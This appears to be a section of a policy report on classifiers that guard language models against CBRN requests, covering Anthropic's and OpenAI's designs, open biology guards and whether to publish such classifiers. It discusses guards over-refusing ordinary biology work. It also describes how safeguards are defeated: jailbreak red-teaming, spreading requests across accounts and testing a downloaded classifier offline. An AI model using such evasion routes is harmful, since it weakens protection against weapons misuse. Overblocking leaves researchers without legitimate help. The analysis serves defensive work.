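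The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and answers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
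| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then full check | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then full check | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and fairly certain. The improvement in security is less certain because testers found very few vulnerabilities, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests. Three more vulnerabilities in the final version would have given it a higher rate per query than the oldest design. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours, but experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the third design, with considerable effort and automated tools.

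Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025. But when they rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so most of the drop did not come from the new architecture.

A low refusal rate across all traffic could also hide a high one among biologists. If 1% of requests concerned biology and all the refusals fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean the system refused 5% of biology requests. The team found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. This fits with LatchBio's finding that closed services refused many legitimate research requests.

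A probe could suit open-weight models well, since anyone with the weights can read the internal activations it needs. A developer could publish one with each model, and it would take up almost no memory. But a probe works only with the model it was made for, and retraining that model might make the probe unreliable. The software that runs the model would also have to support the probe, and someone running the model privately could still leave it out.

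### OpenAI's two-stage monitoring of biology

OpenAI's first check looks for anything related to biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of an attack. OpenAI designed the small classifiers in its first check for high recall because Safety Reasoner later checks what they select against a detailed taxonomy and can clear harmless items. OpenAI's system is among the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.

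A subject filter should flag tasks like LatchBio's, because a disguised pathogen genome is still recognisably biology. Safety Reasoner must then identify the hazard, which is harder. OpenAI's announcement gives no recall or false-positive rate for either stage in biology, so outsiders cannot tell how well they work.

gpt-oss-safeguard missed most of LatchBio's concealed threats, but this is a poor guide to how Safety Reasoner would do, because LatchBio gave the guard only a very short policy. Safety Reasoner applies a much fuller one, and it also did better than the guard on OpenAI's own test.

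OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies and a lot of computing power for safety checks, then revises the policies as it learns how people use the model. Revising a policy takes less time than retraining a classifier. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background so that users do not have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene if it finds something unsafe.

### What a hosted system has and a downloaded guard lacks

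A deployer who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard gets OpenAI's method but not its biology taxonomy. They would have to write their own definitions of hazardous work, then find experts to label test cases so they could tell whether the definitions worked.

A guard model also has no memory of earlier conversations unless the deployer supplies them, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers can spread a request across several accounts. The Forum suggests monitoring users over time, which can reveal someone who is systematically gathering information for a weapon even if no single prompt triggers a filter. This requires stored conversations, staff to review them, and accounts that the company can close.

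Companies can also check who their users are. A service that has verified a virologist's identity and employer could answer questions from her that it would refuse from the public, which would reduce the harm from false positives. A guard that receives only the text cannot make this exception. The Forum notes that identity checks raise privacy concerns and that people can get around them with stolen documents.

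Classifiers are also easier to fix on a hosted service. When testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's first design, the company could develop a replacement and install it on its own servers. The developer of a downloadable classifier can publish a better version, but each deployer has to install it, and some will keep using the old one.

None of this requires the main model to be closed. An inference provider that serves open-weight models could store conversations, verify customers and update its guard. But it would have to build most of the system itself, and its customers could move to a provider with fewer checks.

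### Open guards for biology

Several open guards now use methods similar to Anthropic's. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, presents a general-purpose guard with 2,940 subcategories in its constitution. For every harmful subcategory, the developers wrote harmless prompts with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intent. Training on such prompts might make a guard less likely to flag a request just because it names a disease. In the developers' own tests, the smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9% on seven general safety benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain little about weapons, so they do not show whether the method works for biology.

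The specialised guard with the best published results is BioSafe-Guard, which Quan and colleagues built to detect requests for toxic proteins. They took a small language model trained on biomedical papers and retrained it on 300 toxin requests and 300 harmless protein requests. On their 631 test prompts, it caught 98.9% of toxin requests, compared with 84% for Llama Guard 3, and flagged 1% of harmless protein prompts, compared with 11%. Its detection rate fell to 92% when the team presented the toxin requests as legitimate research.

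These figures probably overstate how well BioSafe-Guard would work in practice. The team used different prompts for training and testing, but according to the model card, *BioSafe-Guard*, the training prompts all came from one template and the guard did not learn to handle other phrasings. The guard also reads at most 512 tokens, so it could not process the long data files in many of LatchBio's tasks.

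The same study shows that a low false-positive rate can be misleading. Quan and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same 600 prompts, but started from a model without biomedical training. It flagged only 0.7% of the harmless protein prompts. But when they placed it in front of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the system's score on a biology exam fell from 94% to 56% because the classifier was blocking ordinary questions. The score was 93% with BioSafe-Guard. A specialised guard therefore needs testing on ordinary biology questions as well as on harmless versions of the prompts it was trained on.

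*Constitutional BioGuard v4* (Kim, 2026) presents a biology safety classifier that anyone can download and use commercially. It has 184 million parameters and a constitution of 56 rules. It caught 32% of the harmful biology items in a public dataset and flagged 2.1% of a set of harmless prompts that often trigger refusals. One alternative version caught 62.5% of the harmful items but flagged 55.3% of the harmless prompts, while another caught only 17.1% but flagged no harmless prompts. Kim calls the classifier a research prototype and advises against relying on it alone for important decisions.

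Its companion, *constitutional-bioguard-response*, checks answers. It caught 92.1% of harmful biology answers but also flagged 19.4% of harmless ones, and it flags other kinds of harm almost as often as biological harm. The model card recommends a small general guard, Qwen3Guard-0.6B, which did better on both measures. Llama Guard 3 caught 85.1% of the same harmful answers and flagged only 5.2% of the harmless ones. General guards can therefore detect many openly harmful biology answers, so a specialised guard would mainly need to improve on them when the hazard is hidden.

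A separate project with a similar name, *BioGuard* (2026), came out of a hackathon in April 2026. It looks for dangerous knowledge that builds up over several messages, which most guards are poorly equipped to detect. On artificial test conversations, it caught 28.9% of the hazardous cases and flagged none of the harmless ones.

| Guard | What it checks | Who can obtain it | Recall | False-positive rate |
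|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioSafe-Guard | Requests for toxic proteins | Verified researchers | 98.9% | 1.0% |
| Constitutional BioGuard v4 | Questions with answers | Anyone | 32.0% | 2.1% |
| constitutional-bioguard-response | Answers | People who accept its terms | 92.1% | 19.4% |
| BioGuard | Conversations | Anyone | 28.9% | 0% |

The guards' developers produced all these figures themselves, using different test sets, so the table cannot be used to rank the guards. LatchBio's test of concealed threats included none of the four. As of early October 2026, no open guard made specifically for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons appeared to be available, and no large AI developer appeared to have released one for CBRN hazards as a whole.

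### Risks of publishing a CBRN classifier

Anthropic's method requires a language model to write harmful answers, so the training data for a good CBRN classifier would be dangerous to publish. The developer could keep the data private and release only the weights, but the weights might retain some of the dangerous information. This risk depends on the type of classifier. gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, is a full language model that people can also use as a chatbot. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, the company could apply its earlier worst-case estimates for gpt-oss to this model because OpenAI had added no biological data. A version trained on weapons data would need its own assessment.

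BioSafe-Guard produces only a score, so nobody can ask it to write out what it learned. But the score could help someone judge whether material is hazardous. The terms for *constitutional-bioguard-response* therefore forbid using the guard to produce or refine harmful biological content. The developer would struggle to detect violations on a private computer.

Detailed policies pose a similar problem, since a precise description of what to block could show a reader which steps matter most. Sharma and colleagues still printed their constitutions in full, so Anthropic evidently considered general categories safe to publish. Exact boundaries and worked examples would be riskier to publish, but OpenAI recommends including them to make a policy effective.

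The most serious objection to releasing a classifier is that anyone can test a downloaded copy offline. A hosted service can limit attempts, flag suspicious ones and close accounts. An attacker with a private copy can make as many attempts as their computer allows without anyone knowing, then use whatever works against a service that runs the same classifier. Anthropic's testers needed about 198,000 queries to find one serious weakness in the final system, and that many queries would be much harder to make online than offline.

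For this reason, a company is unlikely to publish the classifier that protects its own closed models. It could train a separate one for release, but the two might share the same weaknesses if their training data were similar.

### Ways to release one safely

Offline testing matters only for services that use the classifier. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can already leave the classifier out, so publishing one gives them no new way around it. For a provider with no protection against CBRN requests, even a classifier that skilled attackers can defeat would probably be an improvement. The argument against release is much stronger for a classifier that already protects a more capable closed model.

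Publication would also allow independent checks. By running open guards and examining their output, LatchBio showed that they often gave the wrong reasons for their verdicts. Anthropic's figures come mostly from its own tests, although outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested versions of the system for the company. Outsiders with the weights could measure, for example, how often the classifier blocks vaccine research, without Anthropic's permission.

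A developer could also give the weights only to people it has vetted. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls this kind of approach managed access. In *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), it proposed giving different users different levels of access to AI tools that design biological molecules. Quan and colleagues already do something similar with BioSafe-Guard. They publish the training code but review every request for the weights and prompts by hand, and recipients may not pass them on. This is workable for research, but BioSafe-Guard's licence prohibits commercial use, so an ordinary inference provider could not use it to protect paying customers.

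Inference providers would be the most useful recipients of a CBRN classifier because each one is easy to identify and can protect many users. The developer could require them to secure the weights, install updates and report failures. Leaks would become more likely as the number of recipients grew, and a single leaked copy would let attackers test the classifier offline. The developer could also host the classifier and let providers send it text, as Amazon does with its guardrails. The developer would then keep control of the weights, but providers would have to share their users' conversations with it.

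Sharing a detailed CBRN policy with vetted providers would be simpler, since they could use it with gpt-oss-safeguard rather than a new classifier. As of early October 2026, no shared CBRN policy for gpt-oss-safeguard appeared to be available. OpenAI has published teen safety policies through the ROOST Model Community, but they leave out parts of its internal policies.

The biosecurity benchmark in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* could be a starting point for such a policy. It identifies requests that a model should refuse from the public but answer for verified researchers. It also includes 144 harmless biology prompts, some of them borderline, that a model should always answer. A provider that verifies its customers could give the guard one policy for the public and another for researchers, and use prompts like these to check both.
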